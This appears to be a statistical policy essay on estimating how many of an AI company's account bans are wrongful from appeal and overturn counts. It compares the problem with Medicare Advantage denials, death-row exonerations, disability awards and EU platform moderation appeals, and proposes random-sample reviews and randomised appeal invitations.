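Governments reverse large restrictions too rarely for anyone to calculate an error rate from those reversals, but companies overturn thousands of account bans on appeal. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

The share of bans that were wrong can't be calculated from these numbers, because about 96.5% of the banned accounts never appealed and nobody has reported how many of those bans were mistakes. A critic could divide the overturned bans by the appeals, get 10.6%, and say that more than one ban in ten was wrong, while the company could divide them by all bans, get 0.4%, and say that fewer than one in 250 was.

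The table gives every half-year since July 2024. The company rounds its counts, so the last digit of each percentage is approximate.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
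| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

### From overturned bans to wrongful ones

Let a be the share of bans that users appeal, r the overturn rate (the share of appeals that succeed), and u the share of unappealed bans that were wrong. If the company decides every appeal correctly, then

wrongful share = a × r + (1 − a) × u.

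For early 2026, the wrongful share of bans is 0.4% + 96.5% × u, where u is the share of unappealed bans that were wrong. The wrongful share ranges from 0.4% if every unappealed ban was right to 97% if every one was wrong, or from 42,000 to about 11 million accounts. The three published counts don't rule out either end of that range.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. Its width is 1 − a, so a company with ten times as many bans and the same share of appeals would have an equally wide range. Reviewing more appeals doesn't show how many of the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned.

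The economist Charles Manski developed a general method for problems like this, called partial identification. The analyst works out what the data imply with no assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time, starting with the most believable, and reports the range of possible values after each. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied this method early in the pandemic, when most infected people had never taken a test. Tested people correspond to users who appeal, and positive results to overturned bans. Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020, so the test results alone were consistent with almost any infection rate between zero and 100%.

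Manski and Molinari then assumed that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones, since doctors were mostly testing people with symptoms or known contacts. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. These assumptions put the infection rate in Illinois between 0.1% and 51.7%, which is still a very wide range. The same method gave a useful answer for Italy, where deaths were 12.5% of confirmed cases. Using it, they found that the fatality rate among infected people was at most 8.6%.

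The matching assumption for bans is that u is no larger than r, meaning that unappealed bans are wrong no more often than appealed ones. It narrows the range for the wrongful share in early 2026 to 0.4% to 10.6%, or 42,000 to 1.2 million accounts. The assumption is plausible because innocent users have a real grievance and a better chance of winning, but it is less certain than the COVID version. Wrongly banned users may move to another chatbot instead of appealing, while a spammer with a thousand accounts can write a script that appeals every ban. If unappealed bans were wrong twice as often as appealed ones, the wrongful share would be about 21%.

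Even with the assumption, the top of the range is nearly 30 times the bottom. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, narrows such ranges further by asking how strongly the condition affects who gets tested. For bans, let k be the odds that a wrongly banned user appeals, divided by the odds that a rightly banned user does. If the rulings are correct, Stoye's formula becomes

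wrongful share = r × [1 + (k − 1) × a × (1 − r)] / [k × (1 − r) + r].

| Odds ratio k | Wrongful share, Jan–Jun 2026 | Wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (both groups equally likely to appeal) | 10.6% | 1.2 million |
| 2 | 5.7% | 655,000 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 296,000 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 170,000 |
| No limit (every wrongly banned user appeals) | 0.4% | 42,000 |

If k is between 2 and 10, the wrongful share is between 1.5% and 5.7%. A regulator could work with that range, but it depends on an assumption about banned users that the regulator can't confirm from the company's figures.

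These estimates also depend on reviewers making no mistakes. If reviewers recognise only half of the wrongful bans that reach them and never restore an account they should have kept out, then 21% of the appealed bans were wrong, not 10.6%, and with k at 5 the wrongful share rises from 2.6% to 5.6%. If they also restore some accounts that deserved their bans, the true figures are lower. If the rulings can't be trusted at all, the share could again be anywhere from zero to 100%.

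A regulator should assume a range for the share of wrongful bans that reviewers catch, which the company can check by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue. Assuming instead that up to 40% of failed appeals came from innocent users would fix part of the answer in advance. Stoye makes this objection to Manski and Molinari's assumption about wrong negative results in infection testing. If up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, the upper limit on the infection rate can never fall below 40%, even if every test comes back negative.

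### What the counts leave out

Anthropic publishes one total for bans made for very different reasons. Its help page for banned users lists repeated violations of its Usage Policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service. Only some of these bans are about danger. A harmless person who creates an account from an unsupported country has still broken the rule, so their appeal should fail. Appeals can therefore show that staff applied a rule badly, but they rarely show that the rule itself excludes harmless people.

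Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports that in October 2026 several users complained of losing their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the bans had nothing to do with what the users had asked Claude to do, but they would still be counted in the same total as bans for attempted cyberattacks.

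The grounds for the bans Anthropic counts may also have changed during the series. Its reports on late 2024 and early 2025 mentioned only Usage Policy violations, but its report on late 2025 also mentioned the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. If the company started counting more kinds of ban, rather than just describing them more fully, the rows of the table are not directly comparable.

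Fake accounts also distort the ratios. Suppose that nine in ten banned accounts were fakes created in bulk, that all of those bans were correct, and that nobody appealed them. The remaining 1.14 million bans would then account for all 398,000 appeals, an appeal rate of 35%. At least 3.7% of these remaining bans would be wrongful, ten times the minimum for all bans. The upper limit on the wrongful share of all bans would fall from 97% to about 7%. Knowing the number of bans on bulk-created accounts would therefore remove most of the uncertainty, provided that the company could show that those accounts were fake.

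Duplicates can inflate the number of appeals. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reports them separately in its figures under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. It approved 3,488 appeals from users, rejected 3,935 and classed 865 as duplicates. The approval rate is 42% with the duplicates and 47% without them. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 398,000 appeals include duplicates. Its count of appeal overturns also leaves out any wrongful bans it reversed on its own initiative, for example after noticing a faulty detector.

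Some appeals are also still undecided when the company counts them. Anthropic's help page warns of slower replies than usual after a recent launch. If a third of the appeals from early 2026 were still waiting at the end of June, and all 42,000 overturns came from the other two-thirds, the overturn rate among decided appeals would be about 16%. A company can avoid this problem by tracking each half-year's bans until it has decided every appeal against them.

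Finally, Anthropic's Safeguards team both designs the systems that detect violations and reviews the appeals. Outside reviewers often can't check such rulings. Appeals Centre, which settles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account suspensions, platforms don't provide the content it would need. So Anthropic's overturn rate, which is about a third of the 30% that the European Commission reports for appeals to online platforms, could reflect either more accurate bans or stricter reviewers.

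### Why the overturn rate tripled

Between late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both rose about eightfold, while overturned bans rose 25-fold. The share of appeals that succeeded went from 3.3% to 10.6%. This doesn't establish that Anthropic had started banning people carelessly, because the share of all bans that were wrongful may not have risen. With no assumption about unappealed bans, that share was between 0.1% and 97% in late 2025 and between 0.4% and 97% in early 2026. Even if unappealed bans were wrong no more often than appealed ones, the ranges are 0.1% to 3.3% and 0.4% to 10.6%, which still overlap.

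The number of wrongful bans, however, very probably rose. On the same assumptions, Anthropic made at most about 47,000 wrongful bans in late 2025 and at least 42,000 in early 2026. The number could have stayed level only if the late 2025 total was close to 47,000 and nearly everyone wrongly banned in early 2026 appealed and won.

A single fault could have raised the overturn rate. At the old rate, 398,000 appeals would have produced about 13,000 overturned bans, which leaves another 29,000 to explain. One badly designed detector could wrongly ban that many people in a few days. Anthropic could test this by publishing bans, appeals and overturns by month and by the system that flagged the account. A single fault would show up as a spike in overturns from one detector, whereas a general decline in accuracy would affect many detectors.

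Better review could produce the same rise without any change in the bans. If 11% of appealed bans were wrong in both periods, and reviewers went from catching 30% of them to catching 96%, the overturn rate would rise from 3.3% to 10.6%, and more innocent users would get their accounts back. More lenient reviewers could also raise the rate by restoring users who deserved their bans. To test whether the review had changed, the company could have its current reviewers rule on a random sample of appeals from late 2025 without seeing the original rulings. If they overturned about 10% of those too, the change in review would be enough to explain the rise.

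The mix of appellants could have changed instead. Suppose ordinary customers win 20% of their appeals and spammers win 1%. If customers' share of appeals rose from 12% to 50%, the overall overturn rate would rise from 3.3% to 10.5%, although neither group's chances had changed. Claude did gain many customers in this period. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) cites an analysis of card transactions by about 28 million US consumers, in which the number of paying subscribers more than doubled in 2026. People who pay for an account have more reason to appeal a ban. But subscriber growth of that size can't by itself explain an eightfold rise in bans. Separate overturn rates for paid and free accounts would show how much of the change in the overall rate came from the mix.

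Appeals per ban barely changed, but they would have fallen sharply if most of the extra ten million bans had hit fake accounts that nobody defends. So either Anthropic banned many more real people or the operators of fake accounts were appealing too. A backlog of old appeals is a weak explanation for the next period's overturns. Anthropic had received only 52,000 appeals in late 2025, and more than 80% of those that had not yet succeeded would have had to succeed later to account for all the overturns. Otherwise, the public figures don't help distinguish between worse bans and better review as explanations.

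### Nobody appeals a missed danger

Appeals come from people the company has restricted, so they can't show how many dangerous users it allowed. A person who gets help with a cyberattack has no reason to complain that the safeguards failed. Every appeal comes from the top row of the four-outcome table for blocked requests, and the missed dangers are in the bottom row.

This makes the overturn rate a risky target. The classifier from that table wrongly blocks 9,999 requests in a million and misses 5 dangerous ones. If the developer raised the threshold until it wrongly blocked only 1,000, it would miss about 19 dangerous ones, assuming the same bell-curve scores as before. If people kept appealing at the same rate, successful appeals would fall by about 90%, and the developer could present this as a great improvement even though the classifier now missed nearly four times as many dangerous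 requests.

Platforms face the same gap. X's *Global Transparency Report* for the second half of 2024 warns that its enforcement data may include false positives and makes no attempt to account for false negatives. Some platforms do hear from people who think they have left harmful content up. Automattic, for example, also handles appeals from people whose reports of bad content it rejected. But chatbot conversations are usually private, so bystanders can seldom report them.

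Reinstated accounts are a partial exception, because their owners' later behavior can be observed. Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts. If it banned some of them again for serious misuse, the reviewers had probably let dangerous people back in, and the company could publish how often that happens. But this would measure missed dangers only among users the company had already suspected once.

### What other developers publish

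OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives worldwide totals for government data requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans or appeals. Its data on users' complaints are in spreadsheets published under the DSA and cover only the EU.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that, in these European figures, the company records warnings to users as suspensions of service and counts multiple actions on the same piece of content separately. Dividing successful complaints by suspensions would therefore mix people who lost access with people who only received a warning, and would probably give too low an error rate. In its report for 2024, OpenAI says that users can generally appeal the termination of an account and that a person reviews the appeal. That report's section on accuracy and the possible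 rate of error gives no error rate, but describes staff training and a 42% improvement in an automated moderation model on an internal test.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. Its figures can't be compared directly with the worldwide ban totals, or with OpenAI's, because the services and periods differ.

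Disclosure is patchy across the industry. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed 13 organisations and found that the leaders had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, while the rest had made limited progress. It also found that developers report child sexual abuse material, but that the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. Without knowing that prevalence, a regulator can't calculate a false negative rate, even for a company that publishes every appeal.

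Outside pressure to publish appeals data has also weakened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, and the average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41. Its revised list replaced earlier questions about how developers justify enforcement decisions and handle appeals. The list now includes a question about enforcement statistics but none about appeals, so a developer now loses no points for keeping its overturn rate secret.

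## Who appeals, and how to correct for it

Anthropic's counts leave a wide range for the wrongful share because nobody knows how the banned users who appeal differ from those who don't. A simple model of the choice shows what the difference depends on. A banned user appeals when

q × V > c,

where q is the user's own estimate of the chance of winning, V is the value of getting the account back, and c is the cost of appealing in time and trouble. V is the value over the next best option. It is small for someone who can move to a rival chatbot in five minutes, and it may be enormous for a company that has built its product on the model.

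Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts and 100 of the bans are wrong, so the wrongful share is 10%. Its reviewers restore 80% of the innocent users who appeal and 5% of the guilty ones. Every banned user knows these odds, values the account at $50 and would spend $10 worth of time appealing. The chance of getting the account back is then worth $40 to an innocent user and $2.50 to a guilty one, so only the innocent appeal. The overturn rate is 80%, eight times the wrongful share.

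Now suppose that innocent users can open another account or switch provider, which cuts V to $5 for them. An appeal is then worth only $4 to them, so they don't file one. The guilty users are spammers whose scripts file appeals for free, so they appeal if they have any chance of winning. The overturn rate falls to 5%, half the wrongful share, and every successful appeal is a mistake by the reviewers.

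Real users will be more mixed. The overturn rate is 48% if 60% of wrongly banned users and 5% of rightly banned users appeal, but 6% if those shares are 5% and 40%. The odds ratio k, which is wrongly banned users' odds of appealing divided by rightly banned users' odds, is nearly 30 in the first case and about 0.08 in the second. The range tried earlier for Anthropic's bans started at 1, but free appeals and easy switching could push k below 1, and the wrongful share would then be higher than the overturn rate.

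A company can also change its overturn rate by changing the appeal form. If it starts asking for identity documents, c rises and users who are unlikely to win tend to drop out first, so the overturn rate goes up even though the bans haven't changed. A one-click form would lower the rate, and a regulator could mistake that for better decisions.

Users also decide whether to appeal based on what they believe their chances are. Someone whose ban notice gives no reason can't judge q, and a wrongly banned person may be the most puzzled. For a single blocked request, V is very low because the user can rephrase the question or accept a weaker model's answer, so hardly anyone would appeal. Appeals are therefore a poor source of evidence about safety classifiers, however well a regulator corrects for who appeals.

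### Disputes that reach a judge

Legal scholars have argued about the same problem for forty years. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the lawsuits judges decide are unrepresentative of all disputes, because the parties settle the rest. They also predicted that, under certain conditions, claimants will win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the legal standard.

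Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out how the model works. Each case is a point on a line that measures how badly the defendant behaved, and the claimant wins if the point lies beyond the court's cut-off. Both sides know the cut-off, but each sees the position of the case with some error. Each side uses its own reading to estimate the claimant's chance of winning, and they go to trial when

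claimant's estimate − defendant's estimate > (trial costs − settlement costs) / damages.

Otherwise there is a settlement that both prefer, and the model assumes that they find it.

Suppose the claimant thinks the case lies on the cut-off, and the defendant places it one standard error further in the defendant's favour. They then put the claimant's chance of winning at 50% and 16%, and a gap of 34 points may well be enough for a trial. If both instead place the case two standard errors further in the defendant's favour, their estimates fall to about 2% and 0.1%. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but the gap is only about 2 points, so they settle.

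Trials therefore come mostly from close cases, and close cases fall about equally on either side of the cut-off. As both sides get better at predicting the result, trials become rarer and the claimants' win rate approaches 50%. If appeals against AI restrictions worked like this, an overturn rate near 50% would be compatible with almost any share of restrictions being wrongful.

The prediction that plaintiffs will win half of trials requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. A doctor who fears for her reputation will settle cases she is likely to lose and fight those she is likely to win, so patients will win fewer than half of the trials. The prediction also holds only as the settlement rate approaches 100%. Priest and Klein thought US courts were close to this because only about 1% of cases went to trial. Klerman and Lee point out that judges dispose of many other cases on motions,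 so the settlement rate is nearer two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or less elsewhere.

The most damaging objection is that one side may have private information. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that any win rate at trial is possible in models with such information, depending on the mix of cases. For example, if doctors who know they were careless settle, most of the doctors who go to trial were careful, and they mostly win. Gelbach (2016) found that Shavell's result also holds in a generalised version of Priest and Klein's own model.

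The evidence for a 50% win rate is mixed. Joel Waldfogel found that win rates were close to 50% for types of case that rarely go to trial, and far from it for types that often do. Siegelman and Waldfogel fitted the model to trial rates and win rates together in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, and it matched four of six case types.

The more basic claim, that judged disputes are unrepresentative, has held up much better. In one of the studies that Klerman and Lee review, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, both settled and tried. They found that 10% of the claims involving a real medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't involve one. Another study covers thirteenth-century private prosecutions, in which judges had begun taking jury verdicts even when the parties had already settled. Juries found 37% of the defendants who had settled guilty, compared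 with 82% of those who hadn't. So defendants who went to trial were less often at fault than those who settled in the first study, and more often guilty in the second. A regulator therefore can't infer the direction or size of the selection from other fields.

A banned user doesn't negotiate a settlement with an AI company, so there is little reason to expect overturn rates near 50%, and Anthropic's have been far lower. The argument fits better at the next stage, when the user threatens to go to an outside body and the company can avoid a ruling by restoring the account. If users won half of the disputes that the outside body decided, that would be weak evidence about the millions of bans it never reviewed. Changes in win rates over time may still be informative. Klerman and Lee reject Priest and Klein's view that nothing about the legal standard can be inferred from win rates, because selection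 is only partial outside the limiting case.

### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

The clearest measurement of the gap between an overturn rate and a wrongful share comes from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The insurers require advance approval for many treatments, and they have a financial reason to refuse it because they receive a fixed payment per patient. They must still cover whatever ordinary Medicare would cover.

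*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed, or 9.3% of all refusals. As with Anthropic's bans, the counts don't show how many of the 88.5% that nobody appealed were wrong.

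*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Three were ineligible. Specialists in Medicare's rules checked the other 247, and doctors read the medical records when the answer depended on whether the patient needed the treatment. A treatment counted as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

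An estimated 13.3% of the refusals met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). In the same year, according to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. The overturn rate was therefore about six times the estimated share of refusals that were wrongful.

Selection explains part of the gap. Doctors will appeal when they know that a scan is plainly justified, but they usually accept the refusal of a speculative request. But selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If every successful appeal had exposed a wrongful refusal, the odds of appealing would have to be nearly 50 times higher for wrongly refused patients than for rightly refused ones.

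Insurers probably also reversed many refusals that were correct when made. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds that insurers have a reason to reverse their refusals, because any refusal they uphold goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's public quality rating.

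The inspector general's figures fit this explanation, though loosely. In 2018 insurers overturned about 5.7% of all their refusals after an appeal. In the 2019 sample, only 2.8% of refusals both turned down requests that met the coverage rules and were reversed within three months. So perhaps half of the successful appeals concerned refusals that the inspector general's reviewers would have called correct. If that is right, the odds of appealing were only about 5 times as high for wrongly refused patients as for correctly refused ones, not 50 times. This is uncertain because the sample is small (the confidence interval for the 2.8% runs from 1.4% to 5.7%) and because some appeals take longer than three months.

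This casts doubt on the estimates for Anthropic's bans, which are based on the assumption that reviewers rule correctly and on values of k from 2 to 10. The same method applied to Medicare Advantage in 2019 would have put the wrongful share between about a third and two-thirds, when the true figure was probably under a fifth. Even with a plausible assumption about who appeals, the method gives a bad answer if the company restores people for reasons other than having been wrong.

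Appeals and the 2022 review also apply different reference standards. Some refusals in the sample followed a rule the insurer had added to Medicare's, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. An insurer's appeal staff may apply the same rule and uphold the refusal, whereas the inspector general's reviewers counted the request as meeting Medicare's rules. The reviewers' standard was itself open to dispute, because Medicare officials said insurers could add evidence-based criteria that didn't contradict Medicare's, and the inspector general could not tell whether some of these refusals were allowed.

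The most serious finding is that, by the review's estimate, nearly four in five wrongly refused patients were still without approval three months later. It projected that the 15 insurers wrongly refused 1,631 requests that week and reversed only 343 of them in that time. Yet the insurers reversed every wrongful refusal in the sample that someone appealed.

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, replied that insurers had approved 95% of requests, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Both figures can be right. If insurers refuse 5% of requests and 13% of those refusals are wrong, they wrongly refuse about 0.7% of all requests, which still affects tens of thousands of people a year.

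Newer figures show that ranking decision-makers by overturn rate can be misleading. They come from two HHS OIG reviews of 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* (2026), and from KFF's summary of them. The last column is the product of the two before it.

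| Care after a hospital stay | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Refusals of skilled nursing look more than twice as bad as the other two kinds when judged by the share of appeals that succeed, but the three are fairly close in the share of all refusals overturned. Neither column shows the share of refusals that were wrongful, and nobody has published a random review of these refusals that would show it. Overturn rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86% between insurers, which could mean that some refuse far more carelessly or that some concede far more readily.

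AHIP objected that these newer reports ignored missing documents and other administrative reasons for refusal, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's, 2026). This is a fair reason not to count every overturned refusal as wrongful. It applies less to the 2022 review, in which doctors found that some files already contained all the evidence the insurer had said was missing.

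### Death sentences and disability claims

When nobody can review a random sample, researchers have looked for cases that already receive unusually thorough scrutiny. Samuel Gross, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and colleagues did this in 2014 for wrongful convictions. Lawyers, courts and governors examine death sentences closely because they fear executing an innocent person. But most death row prisoners eventually have their sentences reduced to life imprisonment, and the scrutiny then drops sharply, according to the University of Michigan's *Four percent sentenced to death are likely innocent* (2014).

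The data covered 7,482 death sentences from 1973 to 2004. The Austin Chronicle's *Death Row Study Worse Than We Thought* reports 107 exonerations that came from reviews begun while the prisoner was still under threat of execution. That is 1.4% of the sentences, which underestimates the rate of wrongful convictions because many prisoners left death row before anyone had finished looking for mistakes.

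Gross and his colleagues used survival analysis, a method from medicine that accounts for patients who leave a trial early. They calculated the chance of exoneration in each period among only the prisoners still on death row, then combined the periods. In an invented example, courts exonerate 10 of 1,000 prisoners in the first decade. Another 600 then move to life sentences, and courts exonerate 8 of the remaining 390 in the second decade. The simple rate is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%. The survival estimate is 1 − (990/1,000 × 382/390), or 3.0%.

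Applied to the real data, the method implied that courts would exonerate at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death if all of them remained under threat of execution indefinitely. This assumes that prisoners who leave death row are about as likely to be innocent as similar prisoners who stay. The 4.1% figure is too low if governors and judges tend to spare prisoners whose guilt they doubt, or if even the scrutiny given to death-row cases misses some innocent people. Gross and his colleagues regard the estimate as conservative, and they did not claim that it applies to criminal convictions in general.

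For an AI company, large business customers might be a similar group, since their lawyers and account managers will pursue a mistaken ban for months. If some of them stop appealing when a contract ends, the company could treat those cases like the prisoners who left death row. The result would apply to business customers and perhaps to nobody else, because banning them is very different from banning a free account created last week.

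Hugo Benítez-Silva, Moshe Buchinsky and John Rust took a different approach to US disability benefits, looking for a second opinion on each case that didn't depend on the agency. Outcomes varied for reasons other than health. NBER's *Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process* reports that in 2000, 65% of applicants were awarded benefits in New Hampshire and 31% in Texas, but that difference doesn't show which state was right.

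The economists used a national survey that asked older Americans about their health and whether it kept them from working. They compared the answers of people who had applied for benefits between 1992 and 1996 with the agency's final decisions, after any appeals. They assumed that both were sometimes wrong about whether an applicant was really disabled, but not biased in either direction. On that basis, about 60% of rejected applicants were disabled, and about 20% of those who received benefits were not.

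The survey also covered people who got their benefits, so the study can estimate errors in both directions, unlike a count of appeals. The study's weak point is the assumption that the answers are unbiased. Applicants may exaggerate to a survey interviewer out of habit, or because they sincerely think of themselves as disabled even after being told they are not. If so, the 60% estimate is too high and the 20% estimate is too low.

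An independent body could survey banned AI users in the same way and promise not to pass their answers to the company. It might learn a good deal about researchers and programmers who lost access, but it would learn little about attackers, who have good reason to lie or not answer. The second half of the method therefore doesn't work well for estimating missed dangers.

### Corrections for an AI regime

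An AI company is better placed than any of these researchers, because it has records of every ban and can choose which ones to examine. The most direct correction is to review a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed, much as the inspector general sampled refusals whether or not anyone had appealed them.

Take Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, of which 0.37% ended in a successful appeal. Suppose that reviewers examine 1,000 of the 11 million unappealed bans, chosen at random, and find that 30 were wrong. Then u, the wrongful share among unappealed bans, is about 3%, and

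wrongful share = 0.37% + 96.5% × 3% = 3.3%,

or about 370,000 accounts. Allowing for chance in the sample, the range is about 2.4% to 4.5%. Without the sample it was 0.4% to 97%. The company could also calculate k instead of guessing it. In this example wrongly banned users would have nearly four times the odds of appealing, and about 330,000 of them would have stayed silent.

All this assumes that the reviewers' rulings are correct. But when they review the ban of a user who didn't appeal, they have only the company's own records, without the user's explanation. The outcome of a Medicare Advantage appeal often depends on documents that the first reviewer never had, and the same may be true of appeals against AI bans.

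Randomised invitations to appeal would help with this. The company picks 20,000 newly banned users and sends a random half a short message offering a one-click appeal decided by a person. The others receive the usual notice. In the model, the invitation lowers c for people chosen at random, so any difference between the groups must come from the invitation or from chance.

Suppose 350 of the 10,000 uninvited users appeal and 37 win, roughly Anthropic's present rates, while 1,350 of the invited users appeal and 97 win. The invitation led to 1,000 extra appeals and 60 extra reversals, so about 6% of the people who appeal only when invited were wrongly banned, compared with 10.6% of those who appeal unprompted. With groups of this size, chance alone could make the 60 as low as about 40 or as high as about 80. If the users who still don't appeal are wrongly banned no more often than those who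 appeal only when invited, the overall wrongful share is at most about 6%. Without the experiment, the same assumption gave a limit of 10.6%.

The company could test that assumption by varying how easy it is to appeal. It could send some users a plain reminder, give others a form already filled in, and offer a third group a small credit for completing the form. If the success rate among the extra appellants keeps falling as appeals get easier, the users who never appeal are probably mostly guilty. If it stays flat or rises, many innocent users are giving up.

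Invitations also have problems. Spammers will click too, so the company should count one appeal per person or operator where it can. The message may also make people think the company doubts its decision, which changes q as well as c and may attract a different kind of appellant. It won't reach users who have abandoned the email address or already switched to a rival.

Reweighting by user type is the cheapest correction, since it needs no new reviews. Imagine 100,000 bans, split like this:

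| User type | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Paying individual | 9,000 | 1,350 | 203 | 15% |
| Free | 90,000 | 1,800 | 90 | 5% |
| All | 100,000 | 3,650 | 393 | 10.8% |

Business and paying users file half of the appeals but receive only a tenth of the bans, so they raise the overall overturn rate. Weighting each user type's overturn rate by its share of bans gives 1% × 20% + 9% × 15% + 90% × 5%, or 6.1%.

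But this weighting removes only the differences between types. It still assumes that within each type, people who appeal are innocent no more often than those who don't, and the appeal-choice model gives good reasons to doubt that. The inspector general's review also used weights. It sampled about 1 in 100 refusals from the two insurers with the most refusals and about 1 in 21 from the smallest group, then weighted the results to correct for the different sampling rates. That works because the investigators set the chances of selection themselves, whereas the chances of an appeal depend on users' choices and are unknown.

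A company that can do only one of these should review the random sample and record each user's type. It can then check whether the reweighted figure is close to the rate found in the random sample. If it is, the company can rely on reweighting between samples, though a change to the appeal form or the ban rules would be a good reason to draw a new sample.

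## How online platforms measure wrongful removals and missed violations

Large online platforms already measure some of these errors, partly because EU law requires it. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why and consider an appeal. A user who loses the appeal can take the dispute to an independent body. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms must also publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest ones must report every six months and undergo an independent audit every year.

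According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. As with Anthropic's bans, these figures don't show how many unappealed decisions were wrong. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their decisions to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal. So these appeals, like those against Anthropic's bans, mostly test how a platform applied its own rules.

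### Disputes in which the platform sends nothing

Appeals Centre, one of the independent bodies, checks whether platforms followed their own policies. From April 2025 to March 2026, it overturned 1,714 decisions after reviewing the content and upheld 1,193, so it disagreed with the platform in 59% of these cases. In another 7,378 cases, the platform sent no content, and the Centre ruled for the user by default.

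Counting the defaults as overturned decisions raises the rate from 59% to 88%. But a default ruling is evidence that the platform didn't cooperate, not that its decision was wrong. If the Centre would have upheld all of those decisions after a proper review, the rate would be 17%.

The missing cases also differ from the reviewed ones. In the table below, the total for suspensions is what remains after subtracting the other two rows, so it is approximate and includes a few disputes about pages and groups.

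| Type of dispute | Decisions | Reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | about 5,300 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Content removed | nearly 1,800 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | over 3,200 | over 2,100 | 63% |

Suspensions make up half of all decisions but only about one in twenty of the reviewed ones. Weighting each type's overturn rate by its share of all decisions lowers the overall rate from 59% to about 47%. The 47% still depends heavily on the few suspensions that the Centre could review, which were those for which the platforms sent the content. If platforms tended to send it when their case was strong, the 35% overturn rate for suspensions is too low.

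Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. An outside body with access to the banned accounts' content could check the claim about mistakes.

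### Complaints about what a platform left up

The disputes over content left up are more unusual because they provide evidence of false negatives. Someone who reports a racist post can challenge the platform's decision to leave it up, even though the platform restricted nobody. The Centre agreed with the complainant in about 1,350 of these cases, each a confirmed missed violation. The Centre can often review these disputes without the platform's help because the complainant can send a link to the post. That is probably why it reviewed about two-thirds of them but only a third of the disputes about removed content.

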